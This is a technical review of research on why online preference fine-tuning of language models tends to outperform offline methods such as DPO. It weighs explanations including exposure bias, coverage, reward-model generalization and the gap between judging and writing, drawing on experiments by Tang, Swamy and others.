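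Part of such a gain may be imitation. Some of the models that wrote UltraFeedback's responses are stronger than the models being trained, and DPO raises the relative probability of the responses that the judge preferred. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* makes the connection exact. If the preferred responses follow a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones an independent distribution $\pi_l$, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

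$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and rejected responses sampled from the reference model, this reduces to $\pi_w$, which is also the target of SFT on the preferred responses. In the accompanying experiments, higher-quality preferred responses consistently improved the trained model, while the quality of the rejected responses made little difference.

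*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh et al., 2024) compared DPO with SFT on the preferred responses alone, using the same stored pairs for both. DPO raised the reward much more on two instruction-following datasets. Neither method sampled fresh prefixes, so they can't explain the advantage. DPO also used the rejected responses, whose probability it pushes down. Some contrast between preferred and rejected responses therefore seems to matter, even if the exact quality of the rejected ones does not.

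Offline training also uses model-written prefixes, though. Tajwar and colleagues note that the stored responses typically come from the starting model, so some of the offline gain could come from correcting exposure bias.

### One loss and one set of labels

The most careful comparison of offline and online training is *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), in which Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran both on four public datasets. Three covered summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness respectively, and the fourth, Chat Arena, held side-by-side comparisons of chatbot answers. The trained models had 770 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards.

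An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human judges, relabeled every pair in the datasets and later judged the finished models. The offline runs trained directly on the relabeled pairs. For the online runs, a 770-million-parameter preference model learned from the same labels. The model being trained then sampled two responses to each prompt, and the smaller preference model picked the better one. The online runs therefore had no preference information that the offline runs lacked.

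Both kinds of run minimized the same loss, called IPO:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta h_\theta - \tfrac12\right)^2\right], \qquad h_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

DPO always rewards a larger margin $h_\theta$, whereas IPO aims for a margin of $1/(2\beta)$. With the usual $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5, so the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's should grow to about 150 times what it was under the SFT model.

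A model can score better because training has moved it further from the SFT model, so Tang and colleagues compared models at equal KL divergence from it. Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell as the models began to exploit errors in what they had learned about preferences. At the same KL divergence, online training generally did better, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two. Tang and colleagues plot the results as curves and don't give a single number for the gap, but they call it statistically significant. They tuned the learning rate, $\beta$ and training length for the offline runs but used one fixed setting for the online runs, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the offline runs' lower scores.

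### Replaying the online run in a different order

The online run may do better only because it trains on a wider variety of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every batch of responses and labels from an online run. They confirmed that offline training on those batches in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. They then shuffled the batches and trained a new copy of the SFT model on them, so that it had the same prompts, responses and labels as the online model, but in a random order.

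On three of the four datasets, shuffling removed most of online training's advantage, and the results were little better than with the original offline pairs. On the fourth, Chat Arena, the shuffled data came much closer to online training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm on any dataset, so the responses can be slightly out of date.

The shuffled data also carry the smaller preference model's labels, so that model's greater accuracy can't fully explain online training's advantage in Tang and colleagues' experiments. The model was 70% to 90% accurate in training, while an offline policy's own probabilities picked the better response about 70% of the time at best. In theory, a separate reward model can learn more than DPO from the same labels. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) constructs a task in which only $k$ of $d$ features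 affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a separate reward model can reduce its error to order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. For 10,000 features, ten of which matter, and 20,000 comparisons, these come to 0.5 and 0.07, ignoring constants.

Among the offline runs, a model's accuracy at picking the preferred response in each stored pair had almost no relation to its win rate. The online models wrote better responses than the offline models but did no better than chance at picking the preferred response in the stored pairs.

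Tang and colleagues also tested training on better responses. They sampled both responses in each pair from the final online models and had the 11-billion-parameter model label the pairs. An SFT model trained on these pairs improved only slightly, even though both responses in every pair were far better than its own. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked much better. The original datasets were hard to improve on. The SFT model had trained on both responses in every pair, so those responses were close to what it would write itself.

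Training can satisfy a contrastive loss without changing what the model usually writes. Suppose a model gives responses A and B a combined probability of 1%, and a pair labels A as better. Training can reach the desired margin by shifting probability from B to A within that 1%, leaving the other 99% of the model's output unchanged. If the model has just written A and B itself, they are more likely to be typical of its output, so the same update does more to improve what it usually writes. In Tang and colleagues' offline runs, even the preferred responses became less likely as training went on, and the loss was satisfied because the probability of the rejected responses fell further.

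### What the shuffled runs imply for exposure bias

On three datasets, training on the shuffled data did not produce most of the online benefit, even though every prefix in that data came from some version of the model. This suggests that training on model-written prefixes is not enough to get the online benefit.

This doesn't rule out exposure bias. The relevant prefixes are those that the current model reaches, so they may have to come from that model or one close to it. A shuffled run starts with a mixture that includes text from later versions of the model, and near the end many of its batches come from much earlier versions. The offline datasets were also close to the SFT model's own text, so the gap between offline and online training measures the value of keeping samples up to date and excludes any benefit the initial model-like prefixes had already brought.

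Another experiment by Tang and colleagues counts against the exposure-bias reading. They replaced IPO with ordinary SFT on the better response of each pair, which does not train against the worse one. Online training still beat the original offline data on two of the three datasets they tested, but the shuffled data now did about as well as online training. If a model could learn to handle its own prefixes only while they were fresh, shuffling should have hurt under this loss too. The harm from old samples therefore seems to depend on the contrastive loss. However, this gentler loss moved the models only a fairly short distance, so old samples might matter more after longer training.

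Shuffling also hurt larger models less. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. On two of three datasets, the shuffled runs came much closer to the online ones as model size increased. The gap between online training and training on the original offline data also shrank, but far more slowly. For larger models, which responses are in the dataset may matter more than when the model trains on them.

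### What happens to responses nobody compared

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, offer an explanation based on coverage, which describes how well the stored responses represent what the trained model might write. For a model $\pi$, they measure it by the largest value of

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

over all prompts and responses, where the stored responses come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A ratio of 1,000 means that the model writes some response 1,000 times as often as it appears in the data. Let $\epsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the stored responses. The loss in performance compared with the best possible model is then at most of order $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $C$ is the largest ratio that can arise.

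For DPO, $C$ has to cover every model that training could produce, but for reinforcement learning it only has to cover models close to the reference, because the KL penalty keeps the trained model close. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the trained model can gain at most $2R$ over the reference. A penalty larger than that would leave it with a worse training objective than the reference, so its KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$.

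DPO can shift probability to bad responses that don't appear in its training pairs. Suppose there are three possible responses. The reference model writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third, which is gibberish. The first two are equally good. If training lowers the probability of each from 0.5 to 0.45, the DPO loss doesn't change, because the ratio between them stays the same. The remaining 10% goes to the gibberish, and because no stored pair contains it, nothing in the data lowers its probability again. An online method would sample the gibberish about one time in ten, and the KL penalty would be enormous because the reference model never writes it.

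Song and colleagues turned this into a method called HyPO. It uses the DPO loss on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the current model, which need no preference labels. On Reddit summaries, the win rate was 42.2% with DPO and 46.4% with HyPO for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and 44.4% and 50.5% for one with 2.8 billion. HyPO also had a lower KL divergence from the SFT model than DPO, at 27 versus 45 for the smaller model and 49 versus 69 for the larger. On an 8-billion-parameter chat model, the AlpacaEval win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO.

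HyPO adds little to offline preference training except a penalty on prefixes the model itself generates. The penalty only pulls the model toward the SFT model on those prefixes, so it can't teach the model to handle them better than the SFT model did. HyPO's gain of four to six points on summaries therefore comes from limiting damage that DPO itself causes, not from correcting the SFT model's exposure bias. Much of the difference between offline and online training could have the same source, in which case it would be weak evidence of how much exposure bias the SFT model had.

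Coverage can still explain why the shuffled runs did poorly, even though their data contained all the good responses the online model ever found. The data lacked whatever other text the new model drifted into during its own training, and only sampling from that model would have revealed that text.

Fresh sampling also improves coverage as training goes on, a benefit that comes from finding more good responses rather than from handling the model's own prefixes better. If the SFT model writes an excellent response once in 1,000 tries, a stored dataset will contain few of them. Once training has raised the rate to one in 50, the next round of samples contains 20 times as many. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that any method that samples only from the starting model needs a number of comparisons at least proportional to $C/\epsilon^2$,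 where $\epsilon$ is now the target error and $C$ measures how poorly that model covers good responses. According to the same analysis, on-policy DPO with large enough batches has an exponentially lower overhead.

### When the best responses are rare

If discovery matters, fresh sampling should help most when the starting model rarely generates good responses. Tajwar and colleagues tested this with rewards they could control. In one task, the reward was highest for the shortest possible responses, which the starting model rarely generated. In another, it was highest for responses of about the average length, 203 tokens, which the starting model often generated. They also varied how many responses the model generated before training on them. The more it generated, the more out of date the last responses were by the time the model trained on them.

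With PPO, the model learned faster and got better results from fresher samples on the first task, but freshness made almost no difference on the second. The same was true of two other algorithms. Fresher samples also increased the reward in a more realistic test, in which a 1.4-billion-parameter model learned to follow instructions. When the goal was far from the model's usual behavior, DPO on fresh samples did better than both offline DPO and the other online methods.

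These gains don't seem to come from correcting exposure bias. A model that writes too much hasn't made an early mistake it must recover from. Tajwar and colleagues also used a toy problem in which a response had ten tokens and its reward was the average of ten separate token scores. A bad first token didn't lower the later scores, yet training on fresh samples still helped. So even when errors have little chance to compound, on-policy training can produce the advantage that people attribute to correcting exposure bias. The experiments don't show how often that happens with real preferences, which may reward both rare kinds of response and recovery from early mistakes.

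### Whether the reward model is right about new outputs

Reinforcement learning can correct a model on its own prefixes only if the reward model judges the resulting text correctly. The way developers train reward models gives little assurance of this. For one comparison, the update to the reward model's parameters $\phi$ is proportional to

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_l)-r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\phi r(x,y_w)-\nabla_\phi r(x,y_l)\big].$$

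Each preference label compares only two stored responses, so the reward that a model trained on these labels gives to unfamiliar text depends entirely on how it generalizes. Inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, keeps adjusting the reward on whatever the language model currently writes. Exposure bias does its harm on unfamiliar text, so the reward model may be least reliable where the language model most needs correction. For example, if no response in the reward model's training data corrects a wrong sum, it might penalize "that should be 102" as clumsy writing.

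Tang and colleagues' data partly support this. They measured how often the smaller preference model agreed with the 11-billion-parameter one on pairs from successive stages of online training, and found that its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original datasets. Each measurement used only about 64 pairs, with a standard error of five or six percentage points, but the decline is consistent with the eventual fall in win rates. Accuracy may also have fallen because the policy's two responses to a prompt became more alike in quality as it improved, which makes the preferred one harder to predict.

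Even so, the preference model stayed more accurate than both the online and offline policies, and online training reached a higher peak before its performance declined. The preference model was imperfect but still good enough to produce a substantial gain. The objection does mean that training can only go so far before someone collects new comparisons, as Meta's team did every week for *Llama 2*.

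### Comparisons on newer models

The gap persists in models about ten times the size of Tang and colleagues'. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained with SFT and preferences. In the offline runs, this model generated all the responses before training began. In the other runs, the team updated the response-generating model every 1, 5, 10 or 100 steps. One reward model scored all the chat responses, and an automatic checker graded the math answers.

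| Training | AlpacaEval | Math500 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO, responses up to 10 steps old | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| DPO, responses up to 100 steps old | not reported | 58.9% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 58.7% |

Offline DPO achieved 46% of the online gain on AlpacaEval and 56% on Math500. The model wrote the responses in every condition, so the rest of the gain came from updating them during training. Slightly old responses worked as well as new ones, which matches Tang and colleagues' result for light shuffling.

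The online runs had other advantages besides current prefixes. Each new response received a new judgment, so the online runs got more information from the reward model or the answer checker. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes through the prompts. On that schedule, offline DPO would have trained on the same responses repeatedly, while online DPO trained on new ones. The team chose the best version of each model on separate prompts, which limits the harm from overfitting. The reward model also favored long responses, and AlpacaEval's correction may not fully remove that effect.

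After online DPO on chat prompts alone, the model's Math500 score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. If online training had mainly taught the model to cope with its own text, that skill should have carried over to other tasks such as math. Some general improvement could have been offset by a larger loss, but most of what the model learned was evidently specific to what the reward model scored highly.

Li and Khashabi tested whether stored responses work better when the model being trained wrote them. They sampled responses once from the starting model and compared them with UltraFeedback's, using the same loss and the same judge. They call the model's own responses on-policy, though they never updated the samples. Overall, the source of the responses made almost no difference. The SFT-only Llama model had a win rate of 15.2% with its own responses and 14.2% with other models', while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct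 had 27.3% and 27.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its own responses gave better results on math and coding, by six to seven points, and worse results on creative writing and recommendations, by about three. An equal mixture was best for both models, at 20.6% and 29.4%. *AIR* (2025) likewise found that pairing one of the model's own responses with one from another model beat using either source alone.

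Sun and colleagues found that whether fresh responses work better than fixed ones depends on the model and its previous training. They ran DPO in two rounds, using either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own, again with one judge throughout. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates.

| Responses used | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
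| Other models', one round | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own, one round | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Other models', two rounds | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Other models', then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Zephyr is the most informative case because it started as an SFT model. Its own responses helped less than other models' in the first round but gave four times the gain in the second. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality ones. On this account, Zephyr's own responses were at first too poor for comparing them to teach it much. Zhao and colleagues make the related point that online preference training can only work with the responses the learner produces. If exposure bias had been the SFT model's main problem, its own responses should have helped most at the start.

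Other results favor a model's own text more strongly, but the responses they compare may differ in more than their source. *CroCo* (2026) trained the multilingual EuroLLM-9B with DPO on responses from a 3-billion-parameter model. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, well below those from the model's own responses. *CroCo* concludes that the source of the data matters and its quality does not, but the other model was a third of the size, so quality may have differed too. In *3D-Properties* (2024), DPO on math problems worked best when the model had written both responses. Using the dataset's correct solution as the preferred response and the model's own attempt as the rejected one made results worse. The solutions were correct, so quality can't explain this. The cause might be a difference in style, because the model can learn to separate the two responses by style without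 learning any mathematics.

Li and Khashabi also checked whether the advantage of a model's own responses grows with length, as it should if those responses prevent errors from compounding. It did not grow for math and coding or for creative writing and recommendations. This is evidence against the idea that their model's own responses helped with math and coding by correcting exposure bias. It is weaker evidence about online training, because the responses came from the starting model, and the trained model's own text became less like them as training went on. Comparing Lanchantin and colleagues' online and offline models by length would be a better test.

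## A summarization experiment that tests six explanations of the online advantage

Online preference fine-tuning usually beats offline fine-tuning even when both start from the same human comparisons. This is puzzling, because sampling new responses and scoring them with a reward model adds no human judgments. Swamy and colleagues tested six explanations on a summarization task. They left out exposure bias, objecting that a language model can only append tokens, but several of their results are still relevant to it.

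### Why the detour through a reward model shouldn't help

Let $P$ be people's true preferences, $D$ the comparisons they made, and $\hat r$ a reward model trained on those comparisons. The reward model can learn about $P$ only through $D$, so a basic result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives

$$I(P;\hat r)\le I(P;D).$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Fitting a reward model can lose information about people's preferences, and sampling from the language model can't add any. Offline training uses the comparisons directly, so it ought to do at least as well as online training.

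Swamy and colleagues proved that under ideal conditions the two routes lead to the same place. Any language model $\pi$ can serve as a reward model if we take a response's log probability as its reward:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y\mid x).$$

Offline training finds the model whose rewards best fit the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula. This is DPO without the reference model. Online training first fits a reward $\hat r$ from some class of reward models to the comparisons, then finds the model that maximizes expected reward plus entropy. If any model were allowed, the maximizer would be $\pi(y\mid x)\propto e^{\hat r(x,y)}$.

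The theorem mainly assumes that the reward models can express exactly the same rewards as the language models, and that training finds the exact optimum at every stage. Both routes then search the same set of rewards for the best fit to the same data, so $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the offline solution. Since $e^{\log\hat\pi}=\hat\pi$, reinforcement learning returns that same solution.

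Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B, and people prefer A 75% of the time. A reward model scores A higher than B by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, and reinforcement learning on these scores gives A a probability of 75% and B a probability of 25%. Offline training makes A three times as probable as B, which gives the same probabilities.

A second theorem covers DPO with its reference model and the usual KL penalty. It also assumes that the class of language models contains the best-fitting of all possible models. Shi and colleagues show that this kind of assumption matters. When neither the class of reward models nor the class of language models contains the right answer, online DPO can beat both offline DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model, even if the two classes match each other. Such misspecification also allows errors to compound in imitation theory, so the second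 theorem leaves out the case where exposure bias should do the most harm.

Both routes can also have many equally good solutions, because the comparisons don't determine the probability of any response they never include. The theorem shows that the two routes share the same set of optimal solutions, but real training may still reach a different one by each route.

### One loss, one dataset and three seeds

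Swamy and colleagues used Pythia models, which are open models made for research, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They first ran SFT on about 117,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then used about 93,000 of the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The reward model and offline DPO both started from the same SFT model and learned from the same comparisons, but the reward model had one added layer that outputs a score. This setup comes close to meeting the theorem's assumption that reward models and language models can express the same rewards.

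For online DPO, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, each at most 53 tokens long. The reward model ranked them, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked summaries became the preferred and rejected responses. The loss and its settings were the same as for offline DPO. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries of 600 posts with summaries written by people. The table gives win rates averaged over three training seeds, from the version of the paper that Swamy and colleagues submitted to ICLR 2026.

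| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Starting from the SFT model, online DPO beat offline DPO by about six points at both model sizes, with the same number of training steps. Longer training doesn't explain the smaller model's further gain in the last row either, because a second pass of offline DPO added only 2.5 points, compared with 9.6 for a round of online DPO. A round of online DPO also improved the offline model's score on the regularized likelihood objective that both methods are meant to optimize, a measure that doesn't use GPT-4o as the judge.

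Offline DPO achieved about 80% of the gain from SFT to online DPO at both sizes. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments with a Llama model, it achieved only about half, but the two studies use "online" and "offline" differently. To save computation, Swamy and colleagues sampled all the summaries once, before each online run began. Lanchantin and colleagues would call such a run offline. The six-point advantage therefore doesn't include any benefit from updating the samples during training. It comes from replacing stored summaries written by many different models with the SFT model's own, and from replacing human labels with the reward model's. Choosing the best and worst of 25 summaries may also give a clearer contrast than a typical stored pair.

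### Five explanations that leave something out

Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues reply that the reward model's labels on those samples add no information beyond what was already in the comparisons or the starting model. Given the reward model, one could in principle compute the best policy without sampling from the current one. They didn't test this explanation experimentally, and their argument leaves open the possibility that on-policy samples help in practice. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but knowing the rules doesn't make anyone a good player. Similarly, on-policy samples could direct training to the prefixes where a model goes wrong without adding any information about what people prefer, which is how correcting exposure bias would help.

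The next explanation is that offline methods fail to keep the model close to the reference model, as in Song and colleagues' account of coverage. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but they give reasons to think it isn't the full explanation. Adding a KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap to online methods. SimPO, an offline method with no reference model, does well on several benchmarks. Online methods also outperform offline ones on some tasks where staying close to the reference model matters little.

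Their last reason is that both sides of their comparison use the same regularizer. This reason is weak because Song and colleagues argue that the same loss restrains a model less well when its training pairs don't cover the outputs it generates. The comparison also doesn't hold KL divergence equal across models, whereas Tang and colleagues' does. In the runs that start from the offline DPO model, that model becomes the new reference, so training can move further from the SFT model than offline DPO would allow.

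Online training might also make the optimization problem easier. Extra samples can make a solution easier to find even if they are logically redundant, just as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier though the original clues already fix the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added the posts from the SFT dataset to the online runs, which nearly tripled the number of training pairs. Win rates rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. More redundant data evidently didn't help much beyond the first batch, but the first batch could still have made the problem easier. Similarly, any benefit from reducing exposure bias by training on the model's own text must have come from the first batch.

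A reward model might benefit more than a language model from varied data, and the human comparisons include summaries by many different models. To test this explanation, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the 1.4-billion-parameter SFT model wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o chose the better one. If varied data explained the online advantage, the advantage should have shrunk on this dataset.

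| Training on the narrower dataset | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 56.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 58.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 65.2% |

A round of online DPO after offline DPO still added 8.4 points, so varied data can't be the main reason for the online advantage. But online DPO started from the SFT model now beat offline DPO by 2.0 points, down from 6.4. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since both methods now train on the SFT model's summaries and differ mainly in where the labels come from.

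Offline DPO did much better with the SFT model's own summaries (56.8%) than with stored summaries by other models (49.7%). We would expect this if training on its own prefixes reduced the model's exposure bias and improved its summaries. But the labels changed too. GPT-4o both labeled the new pairs and judged the finished models, so offline DPO was learning the judge's preferences. Having GPT-4o relabel the original pairs would show how much of the seven-point gain came from the labels.

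The fifth explanation is that reward models generalize better than language models do to text unlike their training data. Swamy and colleagues compared three ways of scoring a summary after training on the same human comparisons. On held-out comparisons, the separate reward model gave the human choice a likelihood of 0.593, the language model's log probability gave 0.567, and DPO's reward gave 0.526, where 0.5 is chance. For the larger models, the figures were 0.610, 0.598 and 0.545.

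These likelihoods depend on how confident a scorer is as well as on whether it ranks summaries correctly, and DPO's small $\beta$ of 0.05 pulls its predictions toward 50%. But the scorers came out in the same order when each picked the best of up to 25 samples, which depends only on ranking. The separate reward model also had ten times the learning rate and half the batch size of the other two, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. Swamy and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete because it doesn't account for why models trained on the same data from the same starting point should generalize differently, but they don't reject it.

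### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues prefer an explanation that starts from the generation-verification gap, which exists when an answer is easier to check than to produce. They give the example of a maze. Checking a route only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A good summary may likewise be easier to check than to write.

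On this account, the comparisons are enough to learn a fairly simple reward model, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that scores well under it. This search is easier because it covers only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline training has to choose among all policies. In standard learning theory, the data needed to choose from a finite set grows with the logarithm of its size. If only a thousand out of a million policies are optimal for a simple reward, searching only that thousand halves the comparisons needed. Swamy and colleagues proved that offline training would give the same result as online training if it could be restricted to the same policies, provided the language model can represent them all. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction without learning a reward model first.

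This seems to conflict with the equivalence theorem, in which there is a policy for every reward model. The answer is that a simple reward can correspond to a complicated policy. The best policy for reward $r$ chooses each token with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, where

$$Q(x,y_{\le t}) = \log\sum_{y'\,\text{that begins with}\,y_{\le t}} e^{r(x,y')}.$$

To choose the first word of a summary, a language model has to account for the reward of every summary that could begin with that word, while a reward model only has to score one finished summary. DPO learns the token choices directly, so it has to solve the harder problem from the start.

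The account also assumes that neural networks need less data to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to express both. Many results in deep learning suggest this, though researchers disagree about why. Swamy and colleagues didn't measure the complexity of their reward models or policies, so their evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write is indirect. They found that a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose among a 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model did. That could also happen if noise in the human labels limited both reward models equally.

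With unlimited comparisons, offline training should learn the right policy, and the online advantage should vanish. Swamy and colleagues instead trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset, and the advantage stayed roughly constant at 10 to 12 points. They argue that even the full dataset must be far too small to determine a good policy. This is possible, but a constant gap would also fit several of the other explanations. The 10-to-12-point gap is also nearly twice the one in the main results of the paper's later version, which omits this experiment.

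If the generation-verification gap explains the online advantage, an online model should write better continuations even of correct text, because planning ahead is hard even after a perfect opening. If exposure bias explains it, most of the improvement should appear only when the model continues its own text. The experiments didn't compare these two cases. They instead included two tasks on which judging should be no easier than writing.

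### Two-word summaries

If a response is one token long, the best policy follows directly from the reward, because there are no later tokens to consider. The generation-verification gap should therefore shrink as responses get shorter. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, limited to five tokens. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs, wrote the reference summaries, and judged the results on 6,000 posts. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate was 6.3% after SFT, 21.9% after offline DPO, and 23.2% after a further round of online DPO.

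As Swamy and colleagues had expected, the online advantage almost disappeared. The online round raised the win rate by 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 on ordinary summaries. A point means more at some win rates than at others, but the conclusion also holds on the Bradley–Terry scale, where the gains are 0.07 and 0.39.

We would expect the same result from exposure bias, because errors can't compound over two words. The test therefore supports both explanations over any in which length doesn't matter, but it doesn't favor either over the other.

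Low variety among the samples is another possible reason. The model generated its 25 samples at a temperature of 0.1, which raises the ratio between any two token probabilities to the tenth power. If the two most likely first words normally have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the model picks the first one 98% of the time at this temperature, and all 25 samples start with the same word about 65% of the time. Longer summaries have many more chances to differ, but on the two-word task the "best" and "worst" samples may often have been identical or nearly so, which would leave online DPO little to learn from.

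Offline preference fine-tuning raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9% on a task with almost no room for exposure bias, so large gains don't depend on correcting that bias. Some of the gain probably came from learning the format, since the SFT model had been trained on summaries of ordinary length.

### Word overlap as the reward

The other test kept the summaries at their ordinary length and made them harder to judge. Swamy and colleagues replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference appear in the model's summary in the same order. The reward model isn't given the reference. To score summaries perfectly, it would need enough information to reproduce the reference for every post. A model with that information could also generate the reference as its summary, so judging summaries should be no easier than writing them.

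The SFT model generated 25 summaries of each post, and the ones with the highest and lowest ROUGE-L scores formed the training pairs. Offline DPO scored 0.354 on held-out posts. A further round of online DPO gave 0.352, while a second pass of offline DPO gave 0.358. The offline model still had room to improve, but online training didn't help.

On its face, this result counts against exposure bias as the source of the online advantage. The summaries were long enough for errors to accumulate, and online DPO trained the model on its own text as before. If training on its own text were enough to produce the advantage, it should have raised the score.

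The most useful comparison is with the narrower dataset that GPT-4o labeled. In both experiments, the offline pairs were the SFT model's own summaries, so offline DPO had already trained on model-written prefixes. A further round of online DPO added 8.4 points with GPT-4o labels and nothing with ROUGE-L labels. The main difference between the experiments was what the reward model had to learn, although the pairs were also selected differently. GPT-4o chose between two samples, while ROUGE-L scores were used to pick the best and worst of 25.

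This is good evidence that training on a model's own text doesn't help with every reward signal. But we already had a proof of that, since a reward unrelated to quality has no effect on average. A more plausible version of the exposure-bias account is that training on the model's own prefixes helps when the reward is accurate enough to distinguish good continuations from bad ones. The ROUGE-L test counts against this version only if the learned reward was that accurate. Swamy and colleagues don't report its accuracy, and they chose ROUGE-L because they expected it to be hard to learn.

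Older results suggest that the reward model may have been the problem. Ranzato and colleagues' main model improved when it trained on its own outputs with the true overlap score as the reward. Swamy and colleagues also had references for their training posts, so they could have scored the online samples with ROUGE-L itself. If online DPO still gained nothing with exact scores, the case against exposure bias would be much stronger. If it gained, the null result would have come from an inaccurate reward model and would be compatible with either explanation.

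The test also lacks a ROUGE-L score for the SFT model, so we can't tell whether 0.004 is a small or a large part of what training had gained. ROUGE-L measures word overlap, which may miss the improvement in question. In Wang and Sennrich's translation experiments, BLEU, another word-overlap metric, barely rose when hallucinations became rarer.

### A rival explanation and the later version

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes part of the preferred account by showing that a language model can learn to rank responses through its own probabilities without learning to write good ones. The paper proves that the model's reward can put every correct answer ahead of every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta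 = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. A model that started with a one-in-a-trillion chance of answering correctly could then rank perfectly and still answer correctly only about twice in 100 million tries.

They confirmed this with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the hard problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The model's implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but the model never generated a valid route.

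Razin and colleagues suggest that implicit rewards usually generalize worse partly because they depend more on the exact words of a response. Raising the reward of one response can leave a paraphrase unaffected or even lower its reward. A separate reward model works from the network's internal representation, which can be similar for two responses with the same meaning. In tests on six models, separate reward models held up better when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, but implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to math or code.

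This weakens the claim that DPO ranks summaries less well because it has to learn to write them, but it doesn't refute the broader idea that judging is easier than writing. Offline training had taught the route-finding model to judge even though it couldn't write, so its outputs didn't show that skill. Reinforcement learning can use such a skill to improve outputs, but only if the model occasionally samples something worth rewarding.

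The gap between judging and writing also varies with the task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found the gap for factual knowledge only when models' exposure to the facts in training fell within a certain range. It also cites work on other tasks in which models were better at generating than at judging. If the gap drives the online advantage, the advantage should vary in the same way.

The online advantage may also depend on model size. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge code and found that the advantage of an online method over an offline one shrank from 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 at 14 billion. The two methods used different algorithms, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of online data, but they are a reason to be cautious about applying results from small Pythia models to much larger ones.

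ICLR published Swamy and colleagues' study in 2026, with the same preferred explanation. The published abstract adds the claim that online fine-tuning needs less data than offline fine-tuning. The submitted version supports this claim with the argument about a smaller search, but omits the only experiment that varied the number of comparisons. It also restates the equivalence theorem for sets of optima, whereas the first version assumed a single optimum for simplicity.

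Swamy and colleagues expect the online advantage to be larger on tasks that require longer planning, such as extended conversations and work by AI agents. Exposure bias should also do more harm on such tasks, so a larger advantage there would not show which explanation is right.

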